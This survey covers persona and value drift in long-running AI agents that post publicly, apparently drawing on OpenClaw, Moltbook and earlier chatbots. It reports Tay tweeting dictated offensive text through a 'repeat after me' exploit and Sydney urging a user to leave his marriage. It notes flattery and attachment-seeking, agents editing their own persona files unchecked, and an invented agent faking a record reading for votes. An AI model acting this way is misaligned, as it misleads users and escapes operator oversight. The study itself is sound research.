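# Value and Persona Stability in Long-Running AI Agents That Post in Public and Read Replies

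## How an agent that posts in public works, and what in it can change

An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it use tools and act repeatedly without a person prompting each step. Some agents run for weeks, post on social networks, read the replies and votes they receive, and keep notes from one day to the next. Audience feedback means the replies, votes, follower counts and other reactions to an agent's public posts. The operators who set up these agents have reason to ask whether this feedback changes an agent over time, because usually nobody checks each post before it goes out.

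An agent's persona is the character it presents through its tone, self-description, interests and role. Its values are what its choices consistently favour or refuse, which may differ from what it says about itself. Drift is a lasting change in persona or values, relative to a recorded starting point, that nobody decided to make. How likely drift is and how anyone would notice it depend a good deal on how the system handles replies before the agent's next post.

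### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Much of the public evidence comes from agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It connects a language model to messaging apps, files and web tools. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Google or Anthropic. OpenClaw sends the model text and carries out the actions it returns.

Almost everything particular to one agent sits in a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md is the persona file, which describes who the agent is. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, and USER.md holds facts about the operator. MEMORY.md and a dated file for each day make up the agent's memory, the notes it stores and reads later. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, notes in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the agent can edit any of these files.

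Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and people may watch. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, according to Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. Agents post and comment in topic communities called submolts, vote posts up or down, and build up a reputation score called karma. An agent registers with an API key, a password for programs, and may link its account to a human operator. The site reported 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks, but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of new posts in the week to 16 February 2026 had drawn no comments, so many agents get only a few votes or no feedback from their audience.

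### One session, step by step

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and printed the instructions used. A scheduled job started a session for each agent every 20 minutes, for a total of about 400 sessions per agent. A session is one run of the agent, from loading its files to stopping. The message that started each session was one sentence, usually an instruction for the agent to check its Moltbook "heartbeat" and engage as its persona file or operating rules describe.

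OpenClaw first loads SOUL.md into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else. The default AGENTS.md includes an instruction to read USER.md and the notes for today and yesterday. A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes its next output. The model can draw only on this context and its weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while an agent runs. A reply from last week that is in neither cannot affect what the model writes.

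The agent then works through HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist of seven steps:

1. Check the home page for notifications and answer comments on its own posts.
2. Read the 25 newest posts and pick three of interest.
3. Comment on them. Moltbook may respond with a disguised arithmetic problem, which the agent must solve within five minutes before the comment appears.
4. Upvote posts and comments it finds interesting.
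5. Follow any agent whose content it has upvoted several times.
6. Write a post of its own, if it has something to say.
7. Save the time of this check to a small file.

Direct reactions to the agent's own posts arrive with the notifications. The feed shows other agents' writing, newest first rather than most popular first, so it gave these thirteen agents little information about what readers reward. The last step, as written, stores only a time. If another agent praised a joke, a later session has a record of that only if the conversation history still holds it or the agent wrote it down for some other reason. The default AGENTS.md encourages such notes, with a warning that anything not in a file is lost at a restart and an instruction to record lessons and mistakes.

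InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major release that changed memory and scheduled work, among other things. In newer installations, the default interval between heartbeats is now 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. The checklist has also moved from HEARTBEAT.md into a stored note, which the agent can replace in full during any heartbeat, changing its own routine.

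### What happens to old context, notes and the persona file

In the thirteen-agent study, each agent continued one conversation across sessions, so its context kept growing. The limit was 200,000 tokens (word fragments) for the Gemini and Claude models and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. When a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw compacts it by having a model summarise the older part and leaving recent messages unchanged. The system prompt, which contains the persona file, is not summarised.

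Compaction loses more of some parts of the history than others. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* page, the summariser receives at most 160,000 characters of a very long history. Half of that is for the newest messages, a quarter for the user's older messages and a tenth for the oldest messages, with samples from the rest of the history. Long text that the agent fetched with a tool, such as Moltbook replies, is included with the middle cut out. The complete history stays on disk, where the operator can read it, but the agent continues from the summary. Wilson and colleagues logged every compaction because it can cause a jump in behaviour that has nothing to do with persona or rules.

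Just before compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent a silent turn to save anything important to the day's notes. A scheduled background process called dreaming later picks entries from those notes and merges them into MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes as a compact layer of lasting facts and decisions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* page, MEMORY.md goes into the prompt at the start of every new conversation, along with files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

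OpenClaw advises operators to use SOUL.md, the persona file, for voice, stance and style, and to put operating rules in AGENTS.md. But the default SOUL.md contains a rule against leaking private matters into shared spaces, alongside instructions to have opinions and be concise, so an edit to the file can change the agent's conduct as well as its tone. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." A line above it instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, but no mechanism enforces this. Wilson and colleagues did not let any of their agents write to SOUL.md because they wanted to prevent personality drift, so their results cannot show how often an agent would update the file if allowed.

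### Five routes from a reaction to later behaviour

| Where the reaction ends up | How long the effect can last | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The present context | Until the conversation restarts or a summary omits it | The operator, in the saved transcript |
| Memory | Until the agent or a person removes the note | The operator, by opening the files, though not how much a note sways a given post |
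| The persona file or another instruction file | Every later session, until someone restores the old text | The operator, by comparing versions |
| The model's weights | As long as that version of the model is in use | The developer knows the training data; everyone else can only test behaviour |
| The operator's own decisions | Until the operator changes the setup again | The operator; readers see only that the posts are different |

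The context route is the quickest. An agent that reads three mocking replies among its notifications may write a more defensive post a minute later. The effect can persist for days if the agent runs in one continuing conversation. If each heartbeat starts a new conversation, which OpenClaw offers as an option, the effect ends with that conversation unless a note preserves it.

Memory lasts longer and is more selective, because what the agent stores is usually its own interpretation of events. A later session will read a stored conclusion such as "Short posts do better" as fact, even if the agent based it on only two votes. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, each indexed entry carries a label for its origin, and neither text from strangers nor anything from a heartbeat session can pass automatically into MEMORY.md. Operators can also delete stored entries that came from chosen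 sessions, a control that dates from OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026). But an agent with file access can still write to its files directly, as OpenClaw's *Provenance* page acknowledges. A smaller gap appears when an operator asks in ordinary chat how a post is doing, and the agent fetches the replies with a tool that does not mark its results as coming from the network. The agent's summary of those replies then counts as its own words and becomes eligible for long-term memory.

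An edit to the persona file affects every later session. It can also change what the agent notices and saves, so a single reaction may pass from context into a note and from the note into the persona file, with each step looking reasonable by itself. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides what can change in an agent into five layers and rates the persona file as the easiest to inspect and restore, memory as harder, and weights as the hardest. OpenClaw's documents do not quite agree about who may write instruction files. The memory rules list AGENTS.md and the workspace instruction files as written only by humans, while the SOUL.md template invites the agent to make changes. An operator who wants the stricter rule has to set file permissions.

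Running an OpenClaw agent does not change its model's weights. They change only when a developer trains a new version of the model on collected conversations, ratings or public posts. That training then affects every agent that uses the new version, including agents that have never posted anything.

The last route is through the operator, who may see that jokes get votes and careful posts do not, and then rewrite SOUL.md accordingly or tell the agent what to post. The audience has still changed the agent's behaviour, as in the other cases, but here a person decided on the change.

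### Drift and its look-alikes

A language model generates each word partly by chance, so the same agent with the same files and the same feed can write different posts on two tries. One sarcastic post therefore doesn't show that the agent has changed. To count as drift, a difference between two periods has to last and be larger than the differences within each period. The feed also affects what the agent writes. An agent that picks three of the 25 newest posts will write about a data breach in the week one happens, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

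Intended adaptation is a change that the operator wanted, as when the operator asks for shorter posts and the agent records the preference in USER.md. The default SOUL.md is a harder case, because an operator who leaves in its invitation to change the file has agreed that it may change, but not to any particular change. It seems best to judge each edit separately. A new line is intended if the agent reports it and the operator accepts it. It is drift if, for example, the agent adds "I don't soften my opinions" after a popular rant and nobody checks the edit. The Bau Lab informally describes a case that mixes the two. A newly installed agent there is generic, and a week later it has an email account, opinions about AI identity and a running feud with a sibling agent. The lab wanted its agents to grow into their surroundings, but the feud was presumably unintended.

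A model upgrade can look much like a change of persona. In the thirteen-agent study, average output length rose from 92 words with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7, while the persona file and operating rules stayed the same. The model can also change by accident. OpenClaw warns that when a heartbeat is set to run on a smaller, cheaper model, that model can stay in place for the next ordinary turn. Another setting saves money by leaving the workspace files out of heartbeat runs, so an agent that posts during one has no persona file in its prompt.

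Humans and the agent can both edit SOUL.md, and their edits leave the same kind of text, so only a log of who changed what can distinguish them. The starting version also needs to be recorded, because two agents "on the default persona" may have begun with different instructions. Under an earlier OpenClaw default file, the agent was supposed to ask before acting externally when in doubt, while under the November 2026 version it is supposed to check before taking public actions that nobody requested.

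### Four kinds of change in one invented agent

Suppose an agent called Tern posts about home weather stations. Its persona file describes a dry, exact hobbyist who checks every reading against a second sensor before publishing it. A typical post reads: "Roof sensor 31.2 °C at noon, shaded sensor 27.9. The roof one is wrong."

Tern's topics would have changed if its posts about whether agents persist between sessions drew more replies and, after three weeks, it wrote about little else. It might still write short, dry sentences and check any reading before publishing it.

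The agent's tone could change while its subject stays the same. A post could open with "You will NOT believe what my roof sensor did today!!" and then give the same two numbers and the same correct conclusion.

Changes in Tern's self-description appear in its profile and in the posts where it talks about itself. For example, "I log the weather for a household in Leeds" becomes "I am an independent forecaster and answer to no household." A reader can't tell from the new sentence alone whether it is only a pose or will be followed by a change in what Tern does.

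Suppose Tern posts "Roof sensor 31.2 °C at noon, a record for this street" without consulting the second sensor, because records get votes. The topic and tone are the usual ones, and the profile still promises checked readings. If Tern does this regularly, its values have changed, but no reader could tell from the post. Software that compares the wording of posts would flag the exclamation marks but miss the false record. To detect the change, someone would have to look at the log of Tern's tool calls or give it a task in which checking has a downside for Tern.

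## What theory predicts about change under feedback

Suppose someone scores the tone of Tern's posts once a day, from 0 for completely flat to 100 for pure clickbait, and Tern starts at 20. Over several weeks the score could follow four patterns. It could vary from day to day around 20. It could take a random walk, in which each day's chance change carries over into the next. It could move towards the tone that the underlying model tends to produce regardless of who is reading. Or the audience could capture the agent, with votes and replies pushing its tone further and further towards whatever gets a reaction.

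An operator would need to respond differently to each cause of change. Hiding the vote counts would not help if the model tends to write in a breathless tone anyway, and restoring an old persona file would be wasted effort if the change was only ordinary daily variation.

### One equation for four patterns

A recursion, meaning a rule that gives the next value from the present one, can describe all of these:

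x(t+1) = x(t) + k(m − x(t)) + b + noise

Here x(t) is the trait score in session t, and m is the score of the starting persona. In each session, the pull back to that persona closes a share k of the gap between x(t) and m, and the audience pushes the score by b. The noise is random variation that averages zero.

The size of k depends largely on the agent's software. If every session opens a new conversation with the same persona file and no notes about earlier posts, the agent starts again from m each time and k is close to 1. If the agent continues one long conversation, or rereads its old posts before writing, some of the tone of its earlier posts carries over and k is smaller.

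If an agent runs one session a day, with a baseline score of m = 20 and a push of b = 0.5 points per session, and nothing pulls it back (k = 0), its average score rises from 20 to 34 over 28 days. With k = 0.1, the pull back grows with the gap between the score and the baseline, and it cancels the push when the gap reaches b/k = 5 points. The average score therefore levels off at 25, and it covers half of that distance in about a week.

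Chance alone can produce changes of similar size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point a day and nothing pulls the score back, the scores of identical agents will have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points (the square root of 28) after 28 days. Roughly a third of the agents would then be more than 5 points from where they began, some higher and some lower. If the score is pulled back with k = 0.1, the standard deviation stops growing at about 2.3 points.

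| Pattern | Values in the equation | Average of many copies | Spread between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed point | k near 1, b = 0 | Stays at 20 | Constant |
| Random walk | k = 0, b = 0 | Stays at 20 | Keeps growing, more and more slowly |
| Pull towards a state the model favours | k above 0, with the favoured state in place of m | Moves fast at first, then levels off | Levels off |
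| Capture by the audience | b above 0, k at or near 0 | Moves steadily while the push lasts | Keeps growing if k = 0 |

Both b and m may change in practice. If readers reward each further step more than the last, the push b grows with the gap between the score and m. In the example with k = 0.1, an extra push of 0.05 for every point of gap would double the final shift from 5 points to 10, and with an extra 0.1 the score would never level off. An agent that can edit its persona file may also move m. If it rewrites the file each day to bring m 5% closer to its current behaviour, the score keeps climbing, in the long run by about 5 points a month, even though the agent is always pulled back towards its persona.

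### What data would tell them apart

Daily scores from one agent are not enough to tell whether its audience is changing it or its underlying model is drifting on its own. An agent with a persona at 20, a pull of 0.1 toward that persona and an audience push of 0.5 follows the same average path as an agent with no audience whose model drifts toward 25 at the same rate, because the two equations are algebraically identical.

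To tell whether a change comes from the audience or from the model's own tendency, researchers have to vary the conditions. They could run copies of an agent with different persona files. If the audience is pushing scores upward, copies that start at 10 and 40 should settle at about 15 and 45. If the model tends toward 25 regardless of the file, both should end near 25. Researchers could also withhold or reverse the votes while keeping the feed the same. Only a change caused by the votes should then disappear or reverse. In existing records, they can compare the real votes with shuffled ones, as *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) did for Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026) instead compared the posts agents made after their most upvoted post with their stated personas.

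An observer needs several copies of the agent, or one long series of scores, to distinguish a random walk from noise around a fixed point. In a random walk, the best guess for tomorrow's score is today's, while with noise around a fixed point the long-run average is a better guess, even after an unusual post.

### Evidence for a pull back

In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that drift in conversations levels off. They measured the KL divergence between a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, as both continued the same conversation. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next word, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

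In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while requests increasingly conflicted with those instructions, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminders of the original goal lowered the average gap in the customer task by 6 to 12%, depending on the model.

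To test whether the gap tends to return to an equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the gap's current size to its change by the next turn. A negative slope means large gaps tend to shrink. In the recursion above, the slope equals −k, and the equilibrium is the gap at which the expected change is zero.

All the slopes were negative, ranging from −0.96 to −2.44. A slope of −1 means that the next gap doesn't depend on the present one, which is what noise around a fixed level would produce. The results therefore give little reason to believe in a slow pull over many turns. A slope steeper than −2 describes swings that get larger each time, so the "equilibrium" of 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders would not be stable under the fitted equation. The rewriting conversations also lasted only eight turns, giving seven changes each, and even a random walk tends to show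 a negative slope in so short a series.

With the reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. Because the measure compares two models, it would miss any change that the conversation caused equally in both.

Still, a reminder suits agents like Tern, because OpenClaw loads the persona file into the model's context in every session. Compaction seems a poor substitute, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found that summarising the old context did not reliably reset persona drift in long coding sessions.

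### States a model favours anyway

An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. In one theory of human culture, small, non-random changes each time someone passes on a story lead different versions towards the same stable form. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applied this theory to language models. In its experiments, one model rewrote a human text and passed the result to the next model.

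The best-known example in conversation comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When two copies talked freely, they usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes and near-silence. Anthropic, quoted in Nautilus, said this "spiritual bliss" state emerged without intentional training for it. When the copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the process to an AI repeatedly copying an image, where a slight bias in each copy builds up into a caricature.

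The favoured state can change with the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later Anthropic tests with 200 conversations per model, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Opus 4, "performativity" for Opus 4.6, and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview. An operator who upgrades the model may therefore see the agent drift in a new direction, even if the audience and persona file stay the same.

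Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. When copies of one model debated each other, the embeddings started out similar across models and then diverged, so that each model's final replies were closer to one another than to any other model's. The pattern persisted when Ko and Geiping stopped assigning sides and when they repeated some of the debates.

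They then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the whole distance. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Partners finished on average 23.6% closer together than their usual endpoints were, but results ranged from slightly farther apart to 68% closer. Much of the movement was also in directions unrelated to the partner's usual endpoint.

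Some of this showed in the models' style. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often, while the partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Opinions, measured by questionnaire after each turn, followed no simple pattern. Some models moved towards neutral, Grok kept a strong position, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Copies of the same model did not simply become more extreme together.

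This is good evidence that models have characteristic ways of talking that they return to in long conversations. It is weaker evidence for attractors in the strict sense, because Ko and Geiping did not give one model several very different personas and check whether they converged. The questionnaires recorded what models said about their opinions, so the debates don't show whether their values would change too. The pairings are probably the closer comparison for an agent on Moltbook, because most of its readers are other agents, and their style could influence it even without votes.

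### Drift that only goes one way

In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) defines alignment drift as a change in which a system's replies gradually depend less on the current message and more on the history of the interaction. Yao expects this drift to continue without levelling off. The paper offers a conceptual framework without new data, and it covers only one person's long-term use of one system.

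The framework separates the literal meaning of a message (signal A) from what the system infers using the context (signal B). If a user writes "I've been working on this error for three hours", signal A is the time spent and signal B might be a wish for sympathy and a solution. The system responds to the inferred wish, and its response stays in the context, where it influences the next inference. When the user approves of a response, that approval reinforces similar responses.

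Yao describes three stages. In the first, the user corrects the system often and reveals little. In the second, the system appears to understand the user, who corrects it less and tells it more. In the third, critical stage, the system applies old strategies to messages that only look familiar, and corrections stop working. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted user refuses to write a report, and the system treats every refusal as a request for an easier way to write it.

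According to Yao, correction can slow drift but cannot reverse it while the conversation continues, because the uncorrected text remains in the context. In the recursion, that would mean k = 0 and a push that never becomes negative. Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task is a small counterexample. LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on two turns, then met it again after a reminder, even though the earlier text was still in the context. Eight turns can't rule out a one-way process over months, but old text alone evidently doesn't prevent recovery.

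Yao also assumes that the system chooses whatever reply will keep the user talking. A model with fixed weights would do this only if its training or instructions had given it that tendency, so the effects of training on approval are a separate question. Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues to support the claim that drift would occur even with a perfectly rational user, but the beliefs that change in that simulation are the user's. One useful prediction the framework makes for posting agents is that clearing the context should stop the process, so an agent that starts a new conversation at every heartbeat should drift less than one that continues the old one.

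### What likes do to people

Audience capture is a natural idea because people respond to likes. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for how often people tweeted and how much outrage they had expressed over the past week, but it could not establish that the likes and shares caused the increase.

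In two experiments by Brady and colleagues, each with 120 people, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged and a neutral political tweet, and they gradually came to choose whichever type earned more likes. Those who had just scrolled through a mostly outraged feed were much more likely to choose outrage on their first try, before receiving any likes, and they then learned less from the likes. These results concern only the outrage people expressed, since the researchers could not measure what they felt.

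Likes can also affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. In an experiment with 176 people, a lower rate of likes made the wait about 11% longer. The study modelled only the timing of posts, so an agent that posts more after a popular post could be following the same pattern with no change in persona.

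### Why votes need not teach an agent

An agent with fixed weights can learn from likes only through what is in its context, whereas a person can learn from them without remembering any particular post.

Even when a model can see scores for its earlier attempts, they may have little effect on how much it improves. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models repeated attempts at programming problems and a text-based science game, showing them their earlier attempts with scores. The models did better with this history than without it, but they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random numbers or left them out.

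In a closer test on programming problems, showing a model ten earlier attempts raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. An attempt's score affected how likely the model was to repeat it at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. Marking every attempt as a failure reduced the copying only slightly, as did telling the model to try something different. The order of the attempts mattered more. The model repeated the best attempt in 13% of answers, instead of 3%, when that attempt came last in the list.

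If this carries over to social media, an agent that rereads its own posts will tend to show inertia, writing more of the same whatever votes those posts received. The feed would also influence the agent more than votes would, much as the outraged feed influenced Brady and colleagues' participants before they had received any likes.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also showed models their past answers with scores, and told them to explore new answers or improve on the best ones. On a puzzle where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 reached a 90% success rate over 50 rounds, compared with 49% when the researchers kept the best of its independent attempts. Results were worse without the scores.

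The two groups used different models and prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues tested no very large models, and they acknowledge that other prompts might make scores matter more. But in both studies, the model was given a list of its attempts with a score for each, and it was trying to solve the same problem again. Wilson and colleagues' Moltbook agents had no such list in their routine, and nobody told them to maximise votes. An operator who supplied both the list and that instruction would make learning from votes more likely.

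Written notes may change an agent's behavior more than the scores themselves do. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a short written reflection on what had gone wrong, copying fell to about 12%, below the rate with no history. A note such as "Short posts do better" could likewise change what an agent does next, even if the vote counts it summarizes would have had little effect.

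## Chatbots that learned or spoke in public, from Tay to Grok

Many people get their idea of how an audience can spoil an AI system from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016. Sydney, which appeared inside Microsoft's Bing search engine in February 2023, and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), later caused similar alarm. All three mostly answered people who wrote to them, so they were simpler than an agent like Tern, which posts without being asked. But strangers supplied much of the text the chatbots worked from, and the companies at least partly explained what went wrong.

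### What users dictated to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay's persona was a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft took it offline, and some of them praised Hitler or abused feminists.

Much of the worst text Tay tweeted came from a "repeat after me" command. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a user sent that phrase, Tay agreed, and Tay then tweeted whatever the user sent next. The words looked like Tay's own in a screenshot that showed only the last tweet.

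Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructs the launch day from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan. A 4chan thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and for almost six hours its users provoked Tay more or less at random, which amused them but did not poison the chatbot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered the command by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions for it on 4chan.

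Thomas first wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and was appearing in later tweets, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. Tay probably did not learn the command itself either. Exploring Possibility Space traces it to a rule for repeating a user's words in ALICE, an old open-source library of scripted chatbot replies. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and inferred this link from how the two systems behaved.

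*Repeat After Me* goes further and reports an analysis of tens of thousands of tweets, which found that almost all the offensive ones came from dictation. The published examples were a small, non-random sample, so "almost all" is hard to check.

### What Tay may have learned

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not responses to the command. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes a user asking whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses another exchange, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answered that "it was made up".

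These replies don't show that users had taught Tay anything. Microsoft had built Tay on what the company called public data and on material from professional comedians, and that data could have contained the same associations before launch. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary machine-made sentence that had joined related words in the wrong way.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, gives a better example of possible learning. A user told Tay that Jews "prolly" did 9/11, and Tay soon tweeted the same accusation without the "prolly". Tay does seem to have taken this claim from the user. But a chatbot can repeat something from the last few messages without storing it for the next conversation, and one exchange can't show whether Tay stored the claim.

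Microsoft's statements at the time did not explain how stored conversations affected Tay's later replies, how soon they could do so, or whether they changed the model or only a collection of phrases. At launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Walker (2016) quotes a developer who told BuzzFeed that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". Both describe adapting to one user, which would not by itself change what Tay wrote to everyone else.

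The company's explanation also changed. On 24 March it told reporters, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (Spokane Public Radio, 2016) quotes another statement from that day, which blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published an apology titled "Learning from Tay's introduction", which Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Fortune, 2016). Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for it. He did not identify the vulnerability, but his description fits the repeat command better than it fits gradual learning.

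The strongest evidence that Tay did learn comes from the Adversarial Threat Matrix, a later catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. According to its entry on Tay, the chatbot used its conversations with Twitter users as training data. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft helped write the catalogue and drew on its own experience with Tay, so the claim has some authority. A fuller version of the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, adds that users skewed Tay's data with the repeat command and that Tay then used the repeated language unprompted with innocent users. Thomas could find no example of this. Microsoft could have confirmed it from its logs, but the case description gives no evidence for it.

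Even if the catalogue is right, "learning" may overstate what Tay did. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them. If so, users could change the phrases Tay drew on, and therefore the topics and tone of its tweets. A change of values would require some consistency, and Tay showed little. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also written "i love feminism now".

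Thomas also quotes a programmer who gives a clearer account of a chatbot picking up bad behavior from a user. The programmer reported on Hacker News that a homemade chatbot had become "casually racist" a day or two after starting up, and used the logs to trace the change to a single vitriolic user. The programmer left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of talking with other people, it made racist remarks much less often, though it never stopped entirely. This is only an anecdote, but the harm came from one person's text and faded as other text diluted it. Tay was not online long enough to show whether its behavior would also have improved.

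Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and never formally relaunched Tay, but it accidentally put the chatbot back online during a test on 30 March. Fortune found it talking to itself and several other accounts, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. The content was harmless, but any agent that reads its notifications can end up replying to itself if the software does not filter out the agent's own posts.

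### XiaoIce and Zo

Before Tay, Microsoft had run the chatbot XiaoIce in China for almost two years without a comparable scandal. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that XiaoIce launched in May 2014 and later reached 660 million users across five countries. XiaoIce's developers at Microsoft wrote the paper, so it is a good source on the design but less neutral on the results.

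To choose XiaoIce's persona, the team collected conversations from millions of people and marked each person's persona as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or other inappropriate material. Most of the desirable speakers were young women, so the team wrote XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. The team designed other personas for other regions.

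Audience feedback did shape XiaoIce, but slowly. The team mainly measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session, typically calculated over one to six months. Zhou and colleagues explain that they chose such a long period because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, but people who get many such replies stop coming back. The team tried new skills and ways of choosing replies, and kept what held users' interest in the long run. By 2018 the average session lasted 23 turns.

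This arrangement gave a group of trolls much less influence than Tay's seems to have done, because one bad afternoon would hardly change a months-long average. It did not remove the pressure to please. In a sample conversation from the paper, a user who had known XiaoIce for seven weeks remarked on how fast it answered, and it wrote, "For you, I'd like to do everything." This was the intended persona rather than drift, since the developers wanted an affectionate companion. But a measure based on how long people keep talking can still favour attachment over good advice, a problem related to the flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

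Zhou and colleagues measured how long people talked to XiaoIce, which does not show that its persona was stable, because a chatbot can keep people talking while its character changes. XiaoIce also worked in easier conditions than Tay. Many of its conversations were private, so trolls had a smaller audience, and Vanian mentions that it may have behaved better because it had learned from a censored web. Even so, a Chinese platform took XiaoIce down in 2017 after it gave politically unwelcome answers, and it later avoided questions containing sensitive terms.

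Microsoft took a similar approach with Zo, the English-language successor to Tay, which launched on Kik in December 2016. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. A year later the news site Quartz found that Zo would not continue a conversation when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even in a friendly way, though it would talk about Christianity. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

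Blocking a topic changes what a chatbot talks about but doesn't change the underlying model. If the model associates a religion with violence, that association remains when the subject comes up in words the block doesn't cover. An operator who checked only which topics Zo discussed after such a block would see a large improvement, but wouldn't know whether anything else had changed.

### Sydney and long conversations

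On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chat feature in Bing that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon found the feature's internal code name, Sydney, in its hidden instructions. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked with it for two hours, and it wrote that it loved him, that his marriage was loveless and that he should be with the chatbot instead.

Microsoft attributed such behaviour to long conversations. After the first week, it reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or draw replies that did not fit its intended tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day, with a question and its answer counting as one turn. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's notice of the change, said that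 very long sessions could "confuse" the underlying model. Microsoft's figures suggested that most users would hardly notice the limits, since the vast majority found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The limit discarded the context after the fifth turn, so nothing a user had coaxed out of the chatbot carried over to the next conversation. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and also let users choose a more precise or more creative tone, according to its blog. The limits eventually reached 30 turns a conversation and 300 a day.

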